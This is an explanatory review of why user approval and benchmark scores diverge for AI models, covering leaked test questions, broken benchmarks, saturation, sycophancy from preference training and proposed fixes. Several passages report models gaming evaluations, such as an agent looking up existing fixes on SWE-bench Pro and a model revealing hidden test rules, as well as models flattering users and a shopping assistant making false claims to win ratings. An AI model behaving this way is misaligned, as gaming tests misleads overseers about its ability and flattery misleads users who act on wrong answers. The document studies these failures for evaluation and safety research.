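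Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks, 60 and 61 out of 95, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality. A programmer who preferred Opus 4 would have had a good reason that the scores didn't show. However, the qualities the tests missed lowered the maintainers' opinion of all five models, and some of the rejected changes hadn't solved the problem at all, so a model can also be worse than its benchmark score suggests. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after review.

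Some newer benchmarks try to cover these qualities. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes coding tasks with instructions a third as long as those in an earlier benchmark, so the model has to work out what the maintainer wants. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, also grades the code's quality.

### Leaked questions

A model can score well on a benchmark because it has seen the questions before. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four base models, which have had only pre-training. Each model answered a test question and then kept writing. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, though none of these were in the prompt.

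ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, along with the official solutions and even a typo. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 35% of GPQA. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of HumanEval, under 1% of GSM8K and none of GPQA. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

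| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction drops ERNIE from first to last, but it is harsh. It cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to 3.7, although the model could surely have solved more of those problems unaided. If the check caught all the leaks, ERNIE's real average is between the two columns.

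*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) tested the effect of leaks by pre-training dozens of models on data containing different numbers of copies of the MATH test. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models benefited more. Adding more fresh data reduced the gain.

Because leaks raise scores, they can make a model look weaker than it is only indirectly, by inflating the score of a model it is compared with. On the original averages, ERNIE leads DeepSeek by seven points. If people preferred a chat model built on DeepSeek's base to one built on ERNIE's, that would look like a gap between preference and benchmarks, but it could be due entirely to leaks inflating ERNIE's score.

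An agent with internet access can look up the answer without having memorised it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix, instead of working one out, in 63% of the tasks it solved. Its score fell sharply when Cursor restricted internet access and hid each project's later history.

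### Tuning to the test

Developers can also raise a score without using the test questions, by training on similar problems or fitting the model to the expected format. Fresh questions are the usual way to detect this. DeepSWE, as Epoch AI describes it, has 113 programming tasks written from scratch, and it grades what the finished program does instead of requiring a particular solution. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that models scoring within 30 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro were spread over 70 points on DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39% to zero. DeepSWE's tasks are also long and difficult, so familiarity with the older benchmark may explain only part of that fall.

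By November, models were doing suspiciously well on DeepSWE too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared scores on 89 DeepSWE tasks with scores on versions that had slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The alterations may have made some tasks harder, which would account for part of the drop.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also stated rules that were not in its instructions. One task on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, is to write a harmony in the style of Bach, with no stated limits on the voices. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave the exact range of notes that the hidden tests allow for each of the four voices. According to an AI judge, it stated hidden rules of this kind on 9 of 63 tasks while solving them normally, compared with one task for its predecessor.

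### When the top scores bunch together

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 benchmarks. They took the gap between the best score and the fifth best, divided it by the uncertainty in that gap to get R, and calculated

saturation = exp(−R²)

The saturation is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 93% and the fifth scores 90%. Akhtar and colleagues would put the uncertainty at 8.8 points, which makes R about 0.34 and the saturation 0.89. They count a saturation of 0.7 or more as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

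That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated uncertainty. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, they based it on the square root of the number of questions, so 400 questions count as only 20. If all 400 counted, the uncertainty in the example would be 2 points and the saturation 0.10, which is low. When they tried the full numbers, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, though the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. The finding that nearly half are saturated is therefore much less certain than the finding that some are considerably more saturated than others.

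Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated, and older ones tended to be somewhat more saturated. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference. Neither did keeping the questions private, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so that comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

An unchanged score on a saturated benchmark is poor evidence that a model hasn't improved. Users might be noticing a difference that the test is too easy or too short to detect.

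### Tests that reject correct answers

Some benchmarks mark good answers wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the reviewed tasks. The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the instructions. In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name failed.

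The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room to show improvement. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did have inside knowledge, as all three could reproduce details of the original fixes from memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, yet the top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. To reach that score, the leading model must have passed about a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Some broken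 tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. On others, a model may have remembered or looked up the answer.

Faults in a public benchmark can hide an improvement that users see, but they don't explain the results of experiments in which researchers knew the right answers. In one such experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models to win approval, and evaluators then accepted more wrong answers.

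### Does learning from users raise test scores?

If users' feedback contains real information about quality, training on it should sometimes improve scores that don't depend on anyone's approval. Jin and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B using two methods. In the first, the model rewrote an unsatisfactory answer using the user's follow-up message, then was trained to favour the rewrite over the original. In the second, the model generated 64 answers to a user's request, and a reward model, given a summary of that user's preferences, picked the best and worst.

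Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, developed a method that needs neither a rewrite nor a reward model. They measured how the probability of each token in an answer changed once the model had seen the user's next message:

signal = log (probability after seeing the message / probability before)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the first unwanted word from 40% to 10%, the signal is log 0.25, or −1.39, and training makes that word less likely. A message on a new subject barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

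| Feedback used in training | Test | Before | After | How it was scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users pointing out errors (Jin) | Four reasoning benchmarks | 26.5 | 31.8 | Known answers |
| Real conversations, reward model (Jin) | AlpacaEval | 20.9 | 77.9 | AI judge |
| Real conversations (Kleine Buening) | IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | Automatic checks |
| Real conversations (Kleine Buening) | MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | Known answers |
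| Real conversations (Kleine Buening) | AlpacaEval | 49.3 | 51.9 | AI judge |

IFEval (which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and the reasoning benchmarks are independent of the training signal. AlpacaEval is less independent, because its judge shares many of people's tastes. Jin and colleagues' human study, in which ten people preferred the trained models' answers to the original model's more than 70% of the time, is also less independent.

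The largest independent gain, 5.3 points on reasoning, came from unusually reliable feedback. Jin and colleagues had no real conversations about hard maths, so they took 10,000 solutions that human annotators had found to be wrong and simulated a user who said roughly where the mistake was. Real users would miss many such errors and complain about some correct steps. Jin and colleagues also did not compare the result with a model that rewrote its answers without any hint, so it is unclear how much the feedback contributed.

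Little of the jump on AlpacaEval came from learning what individual users wanted. A version whose reward model had no information about individual users reached 77.0%, compared with 77.9% for the version that had it. The rewriting method also depended on a reward model to remove bad examples. Without that filter, its average gain on AlpacaEval and a similar test was 3.3 points instead of 17.7.

Kleine Buening and colleagues ran a fairer test, using about 14,000 real conversations, but the gains were small. The figures in the table are for Qwen3-8B. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the model's gain of 1.1 points means it answered about six more correctly. Three other models gained between 0.2 and 1.3 points on IFEval, and their MMLU-Pro scores hardly changed. One of them, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on a set of hard maths and coding prompts. Qwen3-8B also lost 0.6 points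 on those prompts when it trained on conversations not selected for useful feedback.

These studies are good evidence that learning from users doesn't have to damage a model's abilities, and weaker evidence that it improves them. They used written messages instead of thumbs-up clicks. Even written corrections can mislead, because a user may "correct" an answer that was right. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish helpful from harmful feedback.

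### Developers who felt faster

People can also be wrong about how much a tool helps them. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to reduce task time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

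The participants were experts doing familiar work, yet they misjudged whether AI saved them time. But they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without it. Judging whether one answer is useful is easier than judging hours saved, so the trial shows more about people's overall impressions of a tool than about individual thumbs-up ratings.

The slowdown may also be out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less among the newcomers. Both intervals ran from a clear saving to a 9% slowdown, so both results are consistent with no effect.

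METR thinks the real saving is probably larger, because developers who were keen on AI were avoiding the trial. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off. Developers who feel faster now may well be right, even though those who felt faster in early 2025 were wrong on average.

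### What a user can judge

Whether to trust approval or the benchmark therefore depends on the task. The table gives a rough guide.

| What is at stake | Can the user tell when clicking? | Would a typical benchmark tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, length and layout | Yes | No |
| Whether the model understood a vague request | Usually | Rarely |
| Whether a refusal was needless | Sometimes | Only if it tests for this |
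| Whether code runs | Yes | Yes |
| Whether code handles unusual cases | Rarely | If the tests cover them |
| A fact the user didn't know | Rarely | If it is in the test |
| Harm that appears later | No | Rarely |

Users are the best judges of whether a tone suits them or an answer is too long. If a company changes only tone and length, a higher approval rate is good evidence of improvement, and a flat maths score is no reason to doubt it. Approval is a poorer guide to refusals, because users seldom give a refusal a thumbs-up, even when it is correct.

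Code falls in between. Someone who asks for a web page can see at once whether the button works, but probably won't notice that the page exposes customers' passwords. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment missed many errors even though they could run the code.

How informative a heart is also depends on the kind of conversation. Han and colleagues observed that hearts cluster in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing. In companionship chats and personal writing, the user's own taste is much of what counts, so a heart is fairly informative. It is less informative for recommendations, because people usually react before they have read the book or booked the hotel.

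Neither approval nor a standard benchmark is likely to catch harm that appears later. Both missed it in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment.

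## How can the gap be detected and reduced?

A rise in approval after preference training can come from better answers, a nicer style or mistakes that people miss. To tell these apart, a company can run the versions of the model from before and after that training on the same prompts, then measure approval and correctness separately. Wen and colleagues did this on two tasks. The comparison requires a saved copy of the earlier model, prompts with checkable answers, one group of people to rate the answers and another to check them.

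### Comparing the model before and after

The earlier model should be the copy saved immediately before preference training. Comparing the new model with the raw pre-trained one would also capture the effects of any other training in between. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on copies of three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) saved at each stage of training. On the test of social sycophancy, supervised fine-tuning raised scores by 27 to 35 percentage points. The preference training that followed raised scores in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. Comparing only the first and last copies could have led someone to blame preference training for an increase that mostly came earlier. The size of the early increase is uncertain because raw models often write incoherent answers, which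 the researchers excluded. These models also learned from preference pairs, not from users' clicks.

Both copies then answer the same prompts, ideally several times each. Approval ratings should come from people who resemble users, with no answer key and no more time than a user would take. They should rate every answer, since live clicks also depend on who chooses to click. Several people should rate each answer, because noise in single ratings can hide a real difference, as it did when Nie and colleagues tested reward models. Tested against the choice of one randomly picked annotator, a trained model and an untrained one both scored 59.0%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the trained model scored 70.9% and the untrained one 66.8%.

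The company checks correctness with an answer key, by running code, or by asking experts who have sources and enough time. The experts shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or whether the raters liked it. To measure the win rate, people compare the two models' answers side by side, and the company calculates the rate with and without style terms in the Bradley-Terry formula. If a 60% win rate drops to 51% after the adjustment, length and formatting could explain nearly all of the advantage. If it stays at 60%, flattery could still be a cause.

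Comparing two copies gives only two points on a curve, which could miss a rise followed by a fall like the one in Gao and colleagues' gold scores. The company should repeat the measurements at several levels of optimisation pressure, for example using copies saved during training or best-of-N with N at 1, 4, 16 and 64.

In their study of Claude users, Sharma and colleagues did something similar for "disempowering" answers, such as ones that confirm a delusion or pass judgement on someone's partner. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A standard Anthropic reward model then picked the best of N answers. To show how far selection could move the rate of disempowering answers in either direction, they also used two artificial reward models, one that always chose a disempowering answer if it could and one that always avoided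 them. With the standard model, the rate hardly changed as N grew, so its scores didn't favour these answers much, but they didn't penalise them either.

A single training run may not give a clear result. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tracked sycophancy, or inappropriate agreement, over 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning in 40 runs that each emphasised or suppressed a particular value. At the end, 19 of the 20 runs that emphasised a value had a higher sycophancy score than the neutral baseline, and all 20 that suppressed one had a lower score. Yet 38 of the 40 confidence intervals overlapped the baseline's. A company that had trained only one of these models could easily have concluded that sycophancy had not changed.

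### Sorting approval by correctness

Suppose both models answer 1,000 questions and each gets 600 right. A benchmark would score them equally, but approval climbs from 64% to 76%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved | 480 of 600 (80%) | 510 of 600 (85%) |
| Correct, not approved | 120 | 90 |
| Wrong but approved | 160 of 400 (40%) | 250 of 400 (62.5%) |
| Wrong, not approved | 240 | 150 |
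| All approved answers | 640 (64%) | 760 (76%) |

The top row counts right answers that people approved. The 30 extra may come from clearer explanations, which would be a real improvement that accuracy doesn't measure. The second row counts right answers that people doubted or couldn't use, so a fall there is welcome. The "wrong, not approved" row counts the mistakes people caught. Someone who catches a mistake can ask again or look elsewhere, but after training people catch 90 fewer. Those 90 answers are now in the "wrong but approved" row, which counts the mistakes people might act on.

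So three-quarters of the 120 extra approvals went to wrong answers. The share of approved answers that were wrong rose from one in four before training to one in three afterwards. If the company uses these approvals for another round of training, a larger share of the answers it rewards will be wrong.

The approval rate of wrong answers matters most because a rise in it is hard to explain as an improvement. Total approval is more ambiguous, since a model with the original approval rates of 80% for correct answers and 40% for wrong ones would also reach 76% by getting 900 questions right instead of 600. The odds of approval rose by a factor of 2.5 for wrong answers and only about 1.4 for correct ones, so people had become worse at telling them apart. This does not look like raters simply becoming more lenient overall.

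Some innocent explanations still need to be ruled out. The new model's mistakes may be milder, such as a slip in the last line where the old model used a hopeless method, so the experts should also grade how serious each mistake is. The two models may also have failed on different questions. If training fixed 100 answers and broke 100 others, the totals would be the same, but the new errors might be in subjects where mistakes are harder to spot. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

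The method also needs many wrong answers. With 400 from each model, the margin of error on the 22.5-point rise is about 7 points. If both models were right 95% of the time, each would give only 50 wrong answers to 1,000 questions, and the margin would be about 19 points. A company with a strong model has to pick questions the model often gets wrong, so the result applies to hard questions rather than everyday use.

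### Asking with and without a belief

A paired test can reveal whether a model gives in to users, which neutral questions alone can't. It includes each question in a neutral form and again with a wrong belief added, such as "I'm fairly sure muscle turns into fat when you stop exercising." It should also include a version with a correct belief, to catch a model that contradicts everyone. Repeating the neutral version shows how often the model's answer changes even when no belief is added.

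Suppose accuracy on the neutral questions is 80% before and after preference training, but accuracy when the prompt states a wrong belief falls from 72% to 55%. Stating the belief lowered accuracy by 8 points before training and lowers it by 25 points afterwards, but a benchmark of only the neutral questions would show no change.

One of Yang and colleagues' tests counts how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The model answers maths and medical questions, and a second model writes four rebuttals of increasing strength, from a bare contradiction to one that cites a source. The score excludes cases in which the model corrects a wrong answer.

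Different tests of sycophancy can give opposite results for the same model. After preference training, Tülu 3 gave up correct answers less often (45.1% of the time, down from 50.9%) but echoed users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language research more often (92.0%, up from 84.8%). A company that ran only the first test would have concluded that preference training had made the model less sycophantic.

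### Splitting live results and asking again later

Test prompts never quite match what people ask, so the company also needs an A/B test, with the results split by kind of use. Suppose approval rises by 15 points in companionship chats, which make up 10% of conversations, and falls by 2 points in coding chats, which make up 40%. If nothing else changes, overall approval rises by 0.7 points, which looks like a small success and hides the fall in coding.

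The risk of harm also varies by subject. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations and found that about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The figure was under 1% for software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of conversations. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with this potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and the pattern was consistent across subjects. An overall approval rate that mostly reflects coding would be of little use in judging the conversations where approval is least trustworthy.

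The company should classify each conversation by the user's opening message. A chattier model can turn a request for help into a personal conversation, so classifying the whole exchange would make the two versions' groups no longer comparable. Splitting the results also produces false alarms. With ten independent groups and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a "significant" change when nothing has changed.

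The company should ask users for a second rating once they know how things turned out. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment rated the misleading assistant and the helpful one nearly the same at the end of the chat, and only the second rating separated them. Coding tools can collect similar feedback automatically by checking whether accepted code remains in place later.

For advice, waiting a week may not help, because many users never find out that they were misled. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who acted on a false belief that Claude had encouraged still held it afterwards. Others may regret what they did but never return to the conversation to say so. The follow-up therefore has to tell users what they were missing before it asks for a rating. Liang and colleagues did this only for shoppers who had bought something. The others learned nothing new, so their second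 ratings couldn't reflect whether bad advice had put them off a good purchase.

### Warning signs during development

The full comparison is slow and expensive, so developers also watch for signs of trouble that are quicker and less expensive to check. Meta's clearest sign was that two reward models disagreed about version 12 of its character chatbot. The reward models were trained on different conversations and so had different flaws, and an answer that exploits a flaw in one is unlikely to score well on the other. This check fails when both models share a bias, as they may if both sets of annotators prefer answers that express agreement.

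Nie and colleagues also limit how often a new version may beat the previous one according to a reward model. They aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat 65% as the ceiling, since a higher rate suggests that the chat model has moved beyond the kinds of answers that the reward model can judge. The evidence for these numbers is thin, because they come from looking back at a handful of releases, not from an experiment. Elsewhere the paper gives the limit as 70%. The ceiling also applies to one release at a time, so a slow drift towards flattery could stay below it at every release. If a single reward model judged eight releases in a row and each beat the last 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that the eighth would beat the starting version 96% of the time.

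Nie and colleagues also measure stylistic features, such as the number of emojis in an answer or whether it contains the phrase "I feel like". They compare these features in chosen and rejected answers, and track them in the chat model's output after each stage of training. If a feature is much more common in the chosen answers, training is likely to make the model use it more. When they build preference data, they also filter pairs by how much the two answers differ in length and emoji count.

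Emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12, and Meta then changed its annotation guidelines and data to reduce it. But version 11 was one of the most successful releases, so nobody could have identified version 12 as the failure from the spike alone. Counting also detects only the features someone has thought to count, and unwarranted agreement is much harder to count than emojis.

Expert testers can notice a problem before anyone has defined it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. Volunteers are probably keener on the product than most users, and a small team of testers can miss behaviour that appears only with certain people. The promise to block releases works only if the company is willing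 to let a few employees' unease delay a version that users like.

### Limiting what user feedback can do

Once a company has found a gap, the simplest remedy is to give user feedback less weight. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the moderate model, with less weight on hearts, lost less helpfulness than the aggressive one but also gained far fewer hearts. It gained about 14 extra hearts per million messages for each 0.01 drop in helpfulness score, compared with about 11 for the aggressive model, so the tradeoff was only slightly better.

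Even the moderate model said "bye" more often than the baseline. A lower weight mainly slows the drift. It does not correct any bias in the annotators' choices, which supply the main reward.

Nie and colleagues keep thumbs-up predictions out of reinforcement learning and use them only to help rank candidate answers. A model writes several answers to each user message, and the top-ranked one becomes a training example if its reward is high enough. This limits the damage, because picking the best of k answers can make any particular answer at most k times as likely. With k = 4, a flaw that appears in 0.1% of answers can appear in at most 0.4% of the selected examples. But the limit weakens each time the process is repeated. After five rounds, each starting from a model that fully copies the last round's selections, the limit for this flaw exceeds 100% and so has no effect.

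Ranking also uses little of the information about quality that the clicks might contain. Nie and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up scores in an A/B test, so it is unclear whether including them helped.

Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for future work, under which training would reward a high heart score only when the answer also had a high helpfulness score. If a developer just adds the two scores, a goodbye with a high enough heart score can make up for not answering the question. A minimum helpfulness score would prevent this, though a goodbye would still pass when the user really was leaving.

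A company could also set a minimum average helpfulness score for the whole model. If Meta had set it at the baseline's average, it would have rejected both heart-trained models and given up the extra hearts. This protects against answers that are pleasant but useless. It protects much less against persuasive mistakes, because the helpfulness score is a prediction of what annotators will like.

### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

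Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief in the prompt. Their Theorem 6 gives the smallest penalty that stops training from making such answers more common:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the base model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the muscle example, agreement gets a reward of 1.0 and correction gets 0.5, so m₁/m₀ is exp(0.5β) and λ is 0.5 at any level of pressure. With the penalty, both kinds of answer get 0.5, and the model agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training. Shapira and colleagues prove that this model is the closest to what training would have produced without the penalty, among all models that agree no more often than the base model, so the penalty disturbs the other effects of training as little as possible.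 However, it only prevents an increase in agreement and doesn't reduce the original 30%.

A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average. This penalty will be too weak for some prompts and stronger than necessary for others.

The bigger difficulty is that the penalty needs a detector that can recognise agreement with a false belief, even when the user only hints at the belief and the answer only hints at agreement. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in five in the muscle example. The missed answers keep their full reward, so training at β = 4 favours them. Agreement rises from 30% to 49%, but the detector shows a fall from 24% to 17%. The detector still helps, because agreement would have reached 76% without any penalty, but the company would wrongly believe that it had solved the problem.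 In Williams and colleagues' simulations, training similarly led to harmful answers that the judge model missed.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a similar one. They trained a probe to calculate a sycophancy score, S, from the reward model's internal activations, and replaced the reward R with R − λS. They set λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the reward. They used best-of-N, with N up to 32, to choose comments on 300 poems. As N grew, the chosen comments followed the user's opinion of the poem less with the penalty, but more with UltraRM's original reward.

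This is encouraging, but reinforcement learning might expose mistakes in the probe that selection among 32 answers doesn't. Papadatos and Freedman also left open how much the penalty reduces other kinds of quality. The method requires access to the reward model's internals, which most people outside the company don't have.

### Waiting for the outcome

False claims raised the shopping assistant's ratings because simulated customers rated it before they saw the product. Liang and colleagues propose showing evaluators the consequences before they give a rating. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could harm people, so a language model simulates them.

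At the end of a chat, an evaluator has to guess how things will turn out, and the assistant's claims affect that guess. If the simulated outcome doesn't depend on those claims, the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer. With such errors, the simulation can still reward bad advice.

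The human shoppers regretted their decisions much less often with the assistant trained this way. Their first ratings of it also correlated with how much they benefited, unlike first ratings of the assistant trained on immediate ratings. Making an assistant more honest can therefore make users' first ratings more informative. The method also improved outcomes in simulated restaurant and course recommendations. On TrustLLM, it raised the hallucination score from 0.44 to 0.50 (higher is better) but improved the sycophancy score only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

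All of these tasks had outcomes that were easy to define, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Career advice is harder to judge because it can take years to prove right or wrong, and the outcome depends on many other things. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations. Delayed feedback also helps little when somebody asks about history and never finds out that the answer was false.

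### Checking rewards against facts

For questions with known answers, a developer can reward correctness directly, but the evidence suggests that this doesn't eliminate sycophancy by itself. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 both finished training with reinforcement learning that used automatically checked rewards, and in Yang and colleagues' tests, sycophancy rose during that stage in five of six cases. Most of the changes were small, but OLMo 3's rate of echoing users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. One possible reason is that checkable problems rarely include a user's mistaken belief, so training seldom rewards the model for resisting one. A developer could add such beliefs to the problems and keep the same automatic checks, though this wouldn't cover matters of opinion.

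Where no automatic check exists, experts can label a sample of answers, and the developer can use the labels to correct the reward model before training on it. The choice of sample matters a great deal, because a sample of ordinary answers may miss a rare error that training would make common. Suppose a reward model scores one kind of bad answer 1 point too high, putting it 1 point above good answers, and the base model writes such an answer once in 1,000 attempts. If experts check 500 ordinary answers, there is a 61% chance that they won't see any of this kind. Training at β = 10 then multiplies the odds of such an answer by about 22,000, so these answers make up 96% of the model's output.

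Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, recommend a different sample. They start with the answers a model would write after training on the uncorrected reward, and give extra weight to the rarer ones. They prove that

shortfall ≤ (β/2) × C × V

The shortfall is how much worse the final model does than one trained on the true reward, after allowing for the KL penalty. V is the variance of the corrected reward's remaining errors on the sampled answers. C is the largest ratio between how often a model gives an answer and how often that answer appears in the sample, taken over every answer and every model that training might produce. If an answer is rare in the sample but could become common after training, C is huge and the guarantee is useless. The proposed method, envelope sampling, makes the worst-case value of C as small as possible.

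In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the reward with ordinary answers did not reduce reward hacking, but correcting it with envelope samples did. The method needs expert time and a way to sample from a model optimised against the flawed reward. Its guarantee assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the flawed one, which a developer usually can't verify. If the experts miss a mistake, the corrected reward will contain it too.

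*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) calculates the reward from a group of the model's own answers instead of relying on experts. It tested four reward schemes on one dataset, and the two that gave rarer answers a higher reward reduced sycophancy. This kind of reward avoids the cost of labelling, but it doesn't check answers against an independent source of truth. If the model's own view is wrong, the reward preserves the error, so the model can become less sycophantic without becoming more accurate.
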